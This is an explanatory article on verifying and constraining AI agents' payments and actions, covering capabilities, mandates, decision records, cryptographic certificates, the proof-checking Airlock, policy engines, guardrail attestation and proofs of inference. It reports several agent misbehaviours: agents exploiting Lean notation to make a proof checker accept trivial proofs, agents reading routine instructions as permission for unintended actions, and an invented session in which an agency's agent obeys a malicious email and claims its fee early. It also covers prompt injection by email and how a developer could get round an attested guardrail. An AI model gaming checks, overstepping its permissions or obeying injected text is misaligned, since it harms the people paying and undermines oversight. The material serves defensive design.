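Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that identifies a thing and gives the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have to give the compiler one for the output file, and would have none to give for the billing file. In purchasing, each purchase order would carry its own permission to pay one supplier up to the agreed price, and the manager would give the agent no general right to pay invoices. An email that came without such a permission would not lead to a payment. A tight mandate under AP2 works much the same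 way.

This reduces the confusion considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Hardy's compiler would have used the capability its programmers had assigned to each job, but a language model chooses which permission to use for each task after reading the orders and the emails as one body of text. An agent with twenty open orders could still be persuaded to pay the wrong one, although it could not pay a supplier with whom the firm had no order.

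### Signing one thing and seeing another

In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Moving money out of the wallet required several people's signatures. The thieves obtained genuine signatures by tampering with the web interface the signers used to review transactions, so that it displayed a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction the signers actually approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

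In the logic, "A says F" follows from a valid signature on F, regardless of what the signer's screen showed. By that standard, the Bybit signers "said" what the thieves wanted. Requiring several signatures is a good defence against one careless or dishonest signer, but it did not help here because all the signers relied on the same false display.

AP2 requires a *trusted surface* to show the user what they are signing and obtain their informed consent. The surface must not use a language model. This prevents a model from misdescribing the order, but it would not have prevented the Bybit theft, where the misleading interface was ordinary software. A set of mandates and receipts that passes AP2's checks is evidence of what the user signed. AP2 also treats it as evidence of what the user saw, but that depends on the trusted surface having worked properly. A separate device that displays the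 payee and the amount in plain terms, and signs only what it displays, would make the signature better evidence of what the user saw, because an attacker would have to corrupt the device too.

An accurate display doesn't help much if nobody reads it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who receive too many requests for approval start granting them without looking. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a NIST official gave a similar warning about agents at a 2026 conference. If a firm asks its manager to sign forty payments a day, it will have forty valid signatures but little reason to think the manager considered each one. Asking for approval only for payments above a certain amount, or to new suppliers, makes each signature better evidence that the manager considered the payment.

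### Instructions in ordinary language

A manager is much more likely to write "please deal with the supplier invoices while I'm away" than "agent speaks for manager.purchasing". The instruction might permit the agent to pay invoices of up to 2,000 euros, or only to sort them and chase missing ones. It might or might not cover a supplier's request to change its bank details. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had meant to allow.

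South and colleagues conclude that ordinary language is too unreliable to be the only statement of what an agent may do. Phrases such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different settings, and a malicious email can insert extra instructions. They would still let people write in ordinary language, because it is easy and can express things that are hard to put into formal rules. A language model would translate the instruction into a precise rule, the user would correct and approve it, and conventional software would enforce it. In their example, a user lets an agent work on one project's directories but not on the financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of permitted directories that excludes "financials2023".

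The proof does not cover the translation of the user's instructions into a rule. If the model overlooks a financial folder with an unhelpful name, the resulting rule will still be precise, the user may well sign it, and every later check will pass. South and colleagues leave the question of how reliably models translate such instructions to future work. In AP2, the shopping agent similarly works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate. In both designs, the agent or another model may write the terms of the agent's authority, so whether those terms match the user's wishes depends almost entirely on how carefully the user reads the draft. A rule such as "at most 2,000 euros, to suppliers on this list" is easier to check than a long one with many exceptions, which is a reason to delegate in small, simple pieces.

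### Entitled to permit it

The derivation started from the firm's rule, and whoever holds the firm's signing key can write that rule. They could raise the limit to 2 million euros, and the agent's proof would be just as valid. Whether they have the right to do so depends on the firm's constitution, its board and the law.

The manager's step raises a similar question. The firm's rule names manager.purchasing, which lets the manager choose who may pay, but the firm may only have meant for the manager to approve invoices in person. Appel and Felten's basic definition of "says" lets anybody pass on any right they hold. For cases where this is unwelcome, they define a stricter version that counts only statements signed with the party's own key. If the rule used that version, the agent's signature would no longer be enough. But the manager could still sign whatever the agent put forward, and the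 proof would look the same as if the manager had examined every invoice.

The person legally bound by a payment may also differ from the one bound under the logic. Biometric Update reported from the same conference that there is a body of law on delegation, but that it was written with human representatives in mind, such as estate agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said there that the existing legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from the rules on credit cards. A firm that pays by bank transfer might not have that protection.

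Being entitled to make a decision also doesn't make the decision good. The manager may be entitled to give invoices to an agent that is bad at spotting fakes. The agent can produce all eight lines for the forged invoice, with genuine signatures on the first three, because none of the lines covers whether the goods arrived or whose bank account it is.

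## Certificates for individual AI actions

The signed statements and the proof built on them show that the agent had permission to pay 1,800 euros. They don't show whether the bank's charges will take the payment over the limit, whether the firm has already paid the same invoice, or whether anybody could have stopped the payment. In three proposals from 2026, each action has a certificate that can cover more of these points. Wang's certificate is a structured record of how a decision came about. Gabbay's is a cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a policy. Ciliberto and colleagues require a formal proof that a constraint will hold for everything the payment tool can do, according to a model of that tool.

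### A record of the decision

A firm may run agents on several platforms, and the same action looks different on each. On one it is a typed command, on another a tool call, and on a third a step inside a service that another company hosts. Wang wants one record that fits all of them. For the invoice, the five checkpoints would go like this:

1. **Admissibility.** Before anything happens, the system decides whether to allow the payment, allow it with a warning, block it, simulate it first or ask for approval.
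2. **Opening.** The system creates the record to which it will attach everything else.
3. **Assumptions.** The agent's platform records what it relied on, for example that the goods had arrived and that the account number was current.
4. **Approval.** If the policy requires a person's approval, the payment waits for it.
5. **Outcome.** The system adds the result and the evidence, such as the bank's confirmation, and closes the record.

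The third checkpoint wouldn't have stopped payment of the forged invoice, but an investigator would find the assumption about the account number written down and know where to start.

The decision at the first checkpoint depends on both the action and its effects. The record can include whether the action affects anything outside the firm, whether the agent used a company or personal account, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

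Wang also notices that "approved" can mean quite different things, and sorts actions into four classes:

- **Pre-execution gate:** the system could hold the payment until somebody approved it.
- **Delegated runtime control:** a different control system, closer to the agent, enforced the decision, and this one recorded it.
- **Runtime controlled:** the agent's platform made the payment under its own controls, with no hard stop for review beforehand.
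- **Observe only:** the evidence arrived after the payment had gone, or after the agent had given up.

This is probably the most useful idea in the paper. If a file contains the manager's approval but the payment is in the last class, the payment might have gone through even without that approval.

The system replays a "proof", a term Wang uses loosely, by recalculating the record, the risk assessment and a hash of the contents, and comparing them with the stored versions. It reports missing evidence, a changed hash, a changed policy or a materially different risk result. If the firm has since lowered its limit to 1,500 euros, the replay will report a changed policy. No step derives a conclusion from axioms, as a mathematical proof would, and the replay can match the stored results even if the decision was bad.

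Wang works for Ond Holdings, which appears to own OSuite, the commercial product being tested. The test replayed each of 24 cases on four types of platform, for a total of 96 traces. The correct decision was to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, ask for approval in 28 and block it in 24. OSuite got all 96 right. A set of fixed rules got 58 per cent right, and a method that reduces each case to a single risk score got 38 per cent. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40 per cent of their blocks were correct.

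Wang then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of the system | Correct decisions | Sent for approval | Records with a stable hash | Complete proof records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Without facts about the destination and account | 88% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the approval classes | 92% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the layer that protects integrity | 100% | 29% | 0% | 71% |

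The perfect score is weak evidence. Wang maintains both the test cases and the system, and concedes that the score shows that the system's categories closely match the ones the cases exercise. The cases and the rival methods' settings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the rivals were any good. The effective sample may also be smaller than 96, because all the accuracy figures are multiples of 1/24, as one would expect if the platform made no difference to the decision.

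Removing parts of the system is somewhat more informative, because it shows that each part does a different job. Without the facts about the destination, for instance, the system got 12 traces wrong and asked for approval less often. But some of the results follow from the design, since removing the layer that produces stable hashes would almost inevitably eliminate them.

On average, the records contained only 52 per cent of the receipts that the platforms should have supplied, because the test deliberately included platforms that report little or late. This figure may be the most relevant to a firm, since one with a similar mix of platforms would have a record of every payment but large gaps in the evidence behind some of them.

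### A policy as an equation

Gabbay's certificates do contain a mathematical proof. The method starts by turning a logical statement into a number that is zero if the statement is true and positive if it is false:

| Statement | Its number |
|---|---|
| *x* = *y* | (*x* − *y*)² |
| A and B | the number for A plus the number for B |
| A or B | the number for A times the number for B |
| *x* < *y* | 0 if it holds, 1 if it doesn't |

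Take the policy "the amount is at most 2,000 euros and the supplier is approved". Let *a* be the amount in whole euros and *s* the supplier's number, and suppose that the approved suppliers are numbers 17, 42 and 58. The first half of the policy says that *a* < 2,001. Call its number *r*, which is 0 or 1. The second half says that *s* = 17 or *s* = 42 or *s* = 58. The whole policy becomes:

*r* + (*s* − 17)² × (*s* − 42)² × (*s* − 58)² = 0

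For a payment of 1,800 euros to supplier 42, the left side is 0 + 625 × 0 × 256 = 0, so the payment complies. For 2,100 euros to the same supplier, it is 1, and for 1,800 euros to supplier 43, it is 676 × 1 × 225 = 152,100. Neither of these payments complies, and the size of a positive result has no meaning.

The squares prevent two violations from cancelling out. Suppose 42 were the only approved supplier and the translation used *s* − 42 without squaring it. A payment of 2,100 euros to supplier 41 would then give 1 + (−1) = 0 and pass, although it breaks both rules. With squares, no part can be negative, so a sum is zero only if every part is zero. Gabbay uses this to prove that the translation is exact, meaning that the result is zero if and only if the statement is true.

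Equations of this kind are used because they suit modern cryptographic proof systems. A polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere is zero at no more than *d* points. A checker can therefore test a very long list of conditions at one random point, chosen from an enormous range, and will almost certainly notice if any of them fails. This allows a short certificate to be used to check a long calculation, with a tiny chance of error. Some of these systems can also produce *zero-knowledge* proofs, which hide part of the data.

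A practical version also has to express "less than" through equations. Such systems commonly do this by writing the gap between the limit and the amount in binary digits. For a limit of 2,000 euros and an amount of 1,800, the gap is 200, or 128 + 64 + 8, which eleven binary digits can represent. The equation *d*(*d* − 1) = 0 forces each digit *d* to be 0 or 1. For 2,100 euros the gap is negative, so no combination of digits can represent it. But eleven digits can represent any gap up to 2,047, so the same equations would accept an amount of −47 euros. The translation needs another condition to exclude negative amounts. If the compiler (the program that does the translation) left that condition out, every certificate would be a valid proof of a slightly different policy from the one the firm wrote.

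The certificate has six parts:

- an identifier for the policy and for the version of the compiler
- the action, here the payment of 1,800 euros to supplier 42
- the public data that the check needs
- the key for checking proofs
- a hash of the proof system's settings
- the proof itself

The firm first sets the policy, and the compiler combines it with the public data to produce an equation. The agent, or a separate program working for it, then produces the proof. The payment system checks the proof with the approved key and refuses the payment if the check fails.

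The proof establishes that *some* private data exist which, together with the public data, make the equation equal zero. They need not be the real data. Suppose the firm wants to show its bank that a payment complies without revealing its suppliers, so it treats the supplier list as private data. The proof would then show only that a list containing supplier 42 exists, and an agent can always make one up. To prevent this, the public data could include a hash of the real list, signed by the firm. The bank could then check that the payee is approved without learning who else is.

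The method would be worth the trouble in a case like this. The firm's own payment system can read the list, so it can look up a supplier and compare two numbers without cryptography.

Gabbay's longest example is about calculations that build on earlier results. To certify that 2² = 4, the data must also contain 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, and each later entry must point to the one it builds on. On its own, the entry 2² = 4 is true but fails the check because the supporting entries are missing. A certificate could presumably treat a month's payments the same way, with each new total pointing to the previous one.

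Nobody had built the full system when the paper appeared in June 2026. A month earlier, Gabbay and a colleague had presented a proposal for connecting the logic to existing proof systems, and that work was still under way. Gabbay leaves it to future work to develop templates for common actions and measure the resources needed to produce a certificate. The trusted base includes the compiler and the proof system's settings, and a certificate provides no evidence that either is sound.

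### A constraint on everything the tool might do

The policy above is about the request: 1,800 euros to supplier 42. The amount that leaves the account also depends on the bank. Ciliberto and colleagues bring the bank's possible behaviour into the statement that the agent has to prove. They use these ideas:

- A *state* lists the facts that matter to the contract, as the tools would report them, such as how much money the agent has committed.
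- A *constraint* is a condition that every state must satisfy while the contract is running.
- A *tool model* describes what a call might do. For a call that starts in state *s*, it specifies every state *s′* that might occur at any moment during the call, including changes that the call itself doesn't cause.
- A *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- An *obligation* is the statement that the agent must prove before a call can run.

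In its basic form, the obligation for a call is:

for every state *s* that fits the agent's view and satisfies the constraint, the model allows at least one state *s′*, and every *s′* that it allows satisfies the constraint

Suppose the firm treats the 2,000 euros as a budget for everything the agent commits under the contract, including charges. The state is then a single number *c*, the total committed so far. As before, the bank charges at most 1 per cent plus 10 euros. The model of the payment tool therefore allows the total to be anything from *c* to *c* + 1.01*q* + 10 during a payment of *q* euros. If *c* is 0 and *q* is 1,800, the agent has to prove that every number from 0 to 1,828 is at most 2,000, which is easy.

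If the system then records 1,828 euros as committed, a second payment of the same invoice could bring the total to 3,656 euros. The obligation is false, so there is no proof and the payment doesn't run. The permission in the previous section could not prevent a second payment, since nothing used it up. With a budget of 5,000 euros, the second payment would go through unless the contract also barred repeated invoice numbers.

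The words "at any moment" make the obligation stricter than a check on the result. A payment tool might briefly reserve 2,100 euros and then release 300. The final total would be within the budget, but the call would still fail.

The condition that the model must allow at least one state closes a loophole. Suppose the model covers only payments in euros, and the agent asks to pay in dollars. The model then allows no states, so every state it allows trivially satisfies the constraint. Without the condition, the agent could make a payment that the model does not cover.

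Hidden information makes proofs harder. If the agent can see only that less than 100 euros is committed, it can still prove the total will stay below 1,928. If it can see only that less than 500 is committed, it can't prove the payment fits, even if nothing is actually committed. So a false obligation doesn't mean the payment would have exceeded the budget.

### The Airlock

The program that checks the proofs and runs the calls is called the *Airlock*. It holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents, and the agent works inside it and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. Once the contract has started, the Airlock repeats a loop:

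1. It publishes the agent's view of the latest state, with a number.
2. The agent sends a request, which names the tool, the input, the view it relied on and how long the proof remains good, and includes the proof.
3. The Airlock works out the obligation from the contract and checks the proof against it.
4. If the proof is correct and still in time, the Airlock runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
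5. The Airlock reads the new state, adds it to the log and runs a *control step*. This can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

Control steps continue while the agent looks for a proof, so the state may have changed by the time the proof arrives. The agent therefore chooses a number *n* and proves that the call is safe from any state that up to *n* control steps could produce. A larger *n* gives the agent more time to find a proof, but the proof must cover more states.

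In the third step, the Airlock works out the statement itself, as the kernel did in proof-carrying code, because otherwise the agent could prove something easier. The Airlock uses Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs, which lets users define new notation. A user could define the written obligation to mean simply "true", and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation. Their remedy is to build the obligation directly in the checker's internal language, which the agent's notation can't affect.

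Their main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula defines a good hotel, so the two sides agree in advance to accept the ratings of an *expert*, here a particular AI model with a particular prompt. The Airlock also holds a 300-euro fee, which the agency receives when all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. The family gets the fee back if the consulate refuses the visa or if 30 days pass.

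The paper illustrates the contract with an invented session in which the agency's agent behaves badly. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the same 5 from the record. Another hotel gets an 8, and a booking for 900 euros goes through. Next the agent receives an email, apparently from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then claims its fee while the visa is still pending, which also fails. Once the visa arrives, the claim succeeds, and the family cannot withhold the money.

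The calls fail because the agent would have had to prove something false, not because the Airlock detects the commission or the malicious email. The safeguard is weaker where it relies on the expert. The proof for the second hotel shows that the expert gave it an 8, but that score may reflect flattering photographs. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the expert on misleading examples before relying on it.

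### Why the constraint holds

The main theorem has four assumptions:

- **A1, sound checking:** whatever the checker accepts as proved is true in the logic it uses.
- **A2, coverage:** the models include every state that a call or a control step can really reach.
- **A3, initialisation and control:** the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint, and never breaks the constraint afterwards.
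- **A4, execution integrity:** the Airlock runs as described, one operation at a time, and runs a call only after accepting a proof of that call's own obligation.

Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends.

The proof goes through the operations in order. A2 and A3 guarantee that the contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint. Any operation that starts in such a state also ends in one. If it is a control step, every state in its model satisfies the constraint (A3). If it is a call, the Airlock has accepted a proof of the obligation (A4), so the obligation is true (A1) and every state in the tool's model satisfies the constraint. In both cases, the real states are among those in the model (A2). The next operation therefore also starts in a state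 that satisfies the constraint. A separate lemma deals with the delay between the view and the call by showing that the real starting state is one of those that the agent's proof had to cover.

Most of the practical difficulty lies in A2. If the bank raises its fixed charge from 10 to 300 euros overnight, the payment could cost 2,118 euros. The agent's proof would still be correct, but only for the old charges. A2 can also fail if the agent has another route to the bank, so the Airlock has to isolate the agent. The theorem is about the state, which is only a description of the firm's money, and it doesn't establish that the description is accurate.

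Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean-checked version of their definitions and proofs. The check makes an error in the reasoning from the assumptions to the theorem very unlikely, but it can't show that any particular bank satisfies A2. They leave practical evaluation to later work, which would have to measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and whether the system gets enough useful work done for the resources it uses. They ask for rejected calls to be reported alongside violations, since a system that rejects every call never breaks a rule. The October 2026 paper covers a single agent under a single contract.

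### Policy engines

A *policy engine* is a program that decides from fixed rules whether a request may go ahead. The agent makes the request without having to prove anything. Amazon's cloud business made a policy engine for AI agents generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It checks requests at a gateway between the agents and their tools, using rules written in a language called Cedar.

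AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a call overrides any rule permitting it. Cedar has no loops, so a decision always finishes, and identical requests always get the same answer. For the invoice, the firm would write a rule that permits a payment if the amount is at most 2,000 euros and the supplier is on the list. The engine would permit the request for 1,800 euros.

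AWS uses automated proofs to check the rules, not the individual calls. One of its examples is a refund rule that requires the customer to be both gold and platinum, so it can never permit anything. In another, a bulk-discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new rule permits more than the old one, such as a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

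Such checks are particularly useful when a language model has drafted the rule from ordinary language, a service AWS also offers. But a rule can pass a consistency check and still be wrong, for example if it sets a purchasing limit of 20,000 euros instead of 2,000. Comparing it with the old rule would show that it permits more, but a person would still have to recognise the mistake.

Cedar is also *stateless*, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out. It bases each decision on the request and the data that come with it, and keeps no record of the agent's earlier actions. A Cedar rule can limit each payment to 2,000 euros, but a monthly limit requires other software to track the total and supply it with each request.

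Some engines do use the agent's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FORGE, which records which earlier events may have influenced each request. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and a confidential file. The rules are written in Datalog, a simple logical language in which a program can answer every question about a finite set of facts. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which attackers try to mislead agents, FORGE was about as secure as an existing method that tracks the flow of information, and it let agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

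FORGE might help against the forged invoice, but only with a well-chosen rule. A general ban on payments that depend on untrusted text would block every invoice, because all invoices come from outside the firm. A rule that the account must match the supplier list would let the forged invoice through, because a clerk had already added the fraudster's account to it. The firm would need a rule about where the list's entries came from, and FORGE would need a record of the clerk's change. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the facts supplied to the engine are accurate and that the policy matches its author's intent.

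Ciliberto and colleagues argue that fixed rules put too much burden on their author, who must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. A cautious author will write rules that are too strict. In the travel contract, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps three nights within the 2,000 euro budget, but it also rules out one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which totals only 1,900. With proofs, the agent can divide the budget as it likes. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that no safe rule using the same view and models can permit a call whose obligation is false, so the obligation is the most permissive safe test available. If no program can decide in general whether such obligations are true, every safe policy engine must reject some calls that an agent could in principle justify.

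The hotel example makes policy engines look worse than they are. An engine that receives the running total could check that the total plus the new booking is at most 2,000 euros, and so would accept the night at 900 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an engine can apply the exact rule if somebody has worked it out and a program can decide whether it holds. For the invoice, that rule is one line of arithmetic. A firm whose policies are all like this would gain little by making its agent write proofs. It would gain more where nobody has worked out the exact rule and either much of the state is hidden or a tool can respond in many ways. The two methods can also be combined. If somebody has proved that a fixed rule is safe, the agent can use that proof to justify every call the rule permits.

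On the invoice, the designs compare as follows:

| | Wang | Gabbay | Ciliberto and colleagues | Policy engine (Cedar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes with the payment | A record of the decision, the approval and the outcome | A cryptographic proof that the policy's equation is zero | A formal proof of the obligation | Only the request |
| Who has to justify the payment | The control system and any human approver | The agent or its prover | The agent or its prover | Nobody: the engine decides |
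| Bank charges | Covered if the firm's policy considers them | Covered if the policy includes them | Covered up to the most that the model allows | Covered if the rule includes them |
| Second payment of the same invoice | Appears in the records, and stops only if a policy catches it | Stops if the policy covers earlier payments | Stops if it would break the budget or another constraint | Stops if other software supplies the history |
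| Stage reached in 2026 | Tested on 96 secret traces | Mathematics, with no complete system | Machine-checked theorem, with no practical evaluation | Commercial product |

Whichever method the firm uses, the decision has to apply to the payment that actually goes out. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy engine's approval may leave open whether it covers the final version of an action, when it expires, and whether the agent can use it twice. They propose tying each decision to one fully specified action and issuing a permission that works once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, present this as a check that the design can run, not as evidence that it is ready for real payments.

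The decision also has to come from the right program. In the travel contract, anyone may host the Airlock, including a company that neither the family nor the agency knows. A4 assumes the host is running the published software, but a valid proof in the log doesn't show this, because a dishonest program could have written the same log. So the family and the agency need evidence of which program is running before they hand over the passport and the money.

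## Evidence that a stated program ran

*Execution evidence* shows that a named program processed a given input and gave a given output. In the travel contract, the program is the published Airlock software, the input might be a request to book a room for 900 euros, and the output is the decision to allow the booking. The name has to be a hash of the program, because a host could attach a title such as "Airlock 2.0" to any program.

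The simplest way to check a claim that a stated program ran is to run the program again on the same input. This works for a spending rule, but not for an AI model if its supplier keeps it secret or the checker has no computer large enough to run it. The checker then needs evidence from the hardware, a cryptographic proof, or a signed statement from whoever ran the program.

### Hardware attestation

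A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system. If it works as designed, the machine's owner can start a program there but can't read or change its memory. An *attestation* is a signed statement of which program the environment loaded. It comes about in three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, *m*.
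2. **Signing.** The program takes an input *x*, produces a result *r*, and asks for an attestation. The environment signs a document containing *m* and a second hash, *d* = hash(*x*, *r*). The hardware's manufacturer or the cloud company vouches for the signing key.
3. **Verification.** The person checking tests the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the program they expected, and computes *d* again from the input and the result.

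The environment computes *m* itself, but it gets *d* from the program, which could be written to supply any value. The hash *d* is credible only because *m* identifies the program, and anyone can read the program's code and see that it hashes the real input and result.

An operator might also replace the program and keep presenting the old program's attestation. The usual defence is to require the signed attestation to include a new random number from the person checking. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this defence, which resembles the one in Bauer and colleagues' web system.

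*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to *guardrails*, filters that check an agent's messages or tool calls. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users have no way to tell. In the paper's design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The environment measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent as a secret input. Users learn that the guardrail handled their exchange without learning how the agent works.

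A test of the design ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Simulated attacks changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the attestation (100 trials) and the agent's response (100 trials). Verification correctly failed every time. The result is reassuring about the implementation, but it follows almost automatically from how hashes and signatures work, and none of the attacks targeted the hardware.

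In the protected environment, responses and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, or just under 5 dollars a day. That was 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the whole guardrail has to fit in memory.

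One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On a standard set of examples, it caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. An attestation shows only that the guardrail ran, so it would be as valid for an unsafe message the guardrail missed as for one it caught. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as a proof of safety.

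Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can practise against it until something harmful gets through. The measurement also excludes the agent, so if the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the protected environment, it might bypass the guardrail without affecting the attestation. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting the agent only as text, with no code of its own.

The test's attestations also did not cover the models, because both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet. The attestations show that the wrapper sent a message to a service and used the answer, but not which model answered. Running the models on protected hardware, which Nvidia's H100 chips support, would help. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged in April that the technology suited tasks on a single chip better than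 the training of the largest models. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major vendors offered attested runs of their models through their ordinary APIs.

Attestation suits the travel contract. Before handing anything over, the family and the agency can each compute the hash of the published Airlock software and compare it with the measurement. A match supports most of the assumption that Ciliberto and colleagues call execution integrity. The rest depends on the software having no bugs, since the measurement would still match if the published software were faulty.

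### Proofs of model inference

*Inference* means running a trained model. It is a very long calculation, so a provider can prove its result in much the way that Gabbay's certificates prove that an action satisfies a policy. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the proof then establishes this:

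there are weights *W* that match the commitment *C*, and *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) = *y*

*F* is the procedure for running the model, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and *r* is a random seed. The seed matters because a model's output is usually partly random, so a provider who could pick the seed could try many and send the reply it liked best. The verifier knows *C*, *x*, *r* and *y*. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about *W*.

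For the purchasing agent, such a proof would show that the model the firm is paying for wrote the request to pay 1,800 euros. The firm could use it to detect that a supplier had switched to a cheaper model, but not to detect a malicious email, which is part of the input *x*.

These proofs used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a specialised system, zkLLM, at about six and a half minutes for a whole run of a model that size. Two much faster systems, Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industrial partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference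 prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Source of the figures | Model's weights | Length | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | *DiFR* | 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s | No figure given |
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | One run | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
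| FlashProve | Help Net Security | 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | 17 s |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the machines differ and the measurements cover different steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which excludes one-off preparation, gives zkLLM's time as 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. FlashProve works on 24 requests at a time, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

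Proving is still much slower than running the model. It takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable, and Help Net Security gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 341 times for zkLLM. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an older system, zkGPT, took 148 seconds to prove what ran in less than a tenth of a second. An overhead of 50 times would be far too expensive for a free chatbot, but it would be affordable for processing invoices. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so if the agent needed fifty such calls to handle an invoice for 1,800 euros, proving them all would cost 3.20 dollars.

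Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference involves rounding that can vary between machines. The provider therefore has to serve that version. On the main test model, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86 per cent of the time, so safety tests on the original don't automatically carry over. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

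Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token. A looser optional check covers a whole reply. Solberg, whose system is a rival, points out that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. If somebody cut "Pay 1,800 euros once the warehouse confirms delivery" to "Pay 1,800 euros", the reply might still pass, even though it no longer makes payment conditional on delivery.

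Other methods take less computation but prove less. Zhou suggests rerunning a random sample of a provider's work. If a fraction ε of the runs didn't come from the declared model, and the check always detected this, the chance that *n* sampled runs would all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 clean checks, there is 95 per cent confidence that ε is below about 3 per cent. This might be enough to decide whether to keep a supplier, but it is weak evidence about a particular payment unless that payment was in the sample. The method also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer when rerun, and Zhou found that nine models varied widely in this.

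### Signed receipts

A firm that wants to avoid special hardware and computationally heavy proofs can have its control system sign a *receipt* for each decision. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an individual IETF draft from the company ScopeBlind, proposes a format for these receipts. A receipt contains the tool's name, the decision and the time. It can also include a hash of the policy and a hash of the entire previous receipt, including its signature.

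Here are three simplified receipts, with invented four-character hashes:

| Receipt | Content | Hash of previous receipt | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow 1,800 euros to supplier 42 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refuse 2,100 euros to supplier 42 | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Allow 950 euros to supplier 17 | b290 | 4fd8 |

Suppose an intruder changes 1,800 to 1,300 in receipt 1. The signature no longer matches, and the receipt's hash changes to, say, 03aa, while receipt 2 still contains 7c1e. If the firm itself makes the change, it can use its signing key to give the altered receipt a valid signature, but the link to receipt 2 is still broken. To repair it, the firm has to put 03aa into receipt 2 and sign that receipt again. This changes receipt 2's hash, so the firm has to put the new hash into receipt 3 and sign that again too. The whole chain is then consistent, and only somebody who had kept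 the old final hash, 4fd8, could detect the change.

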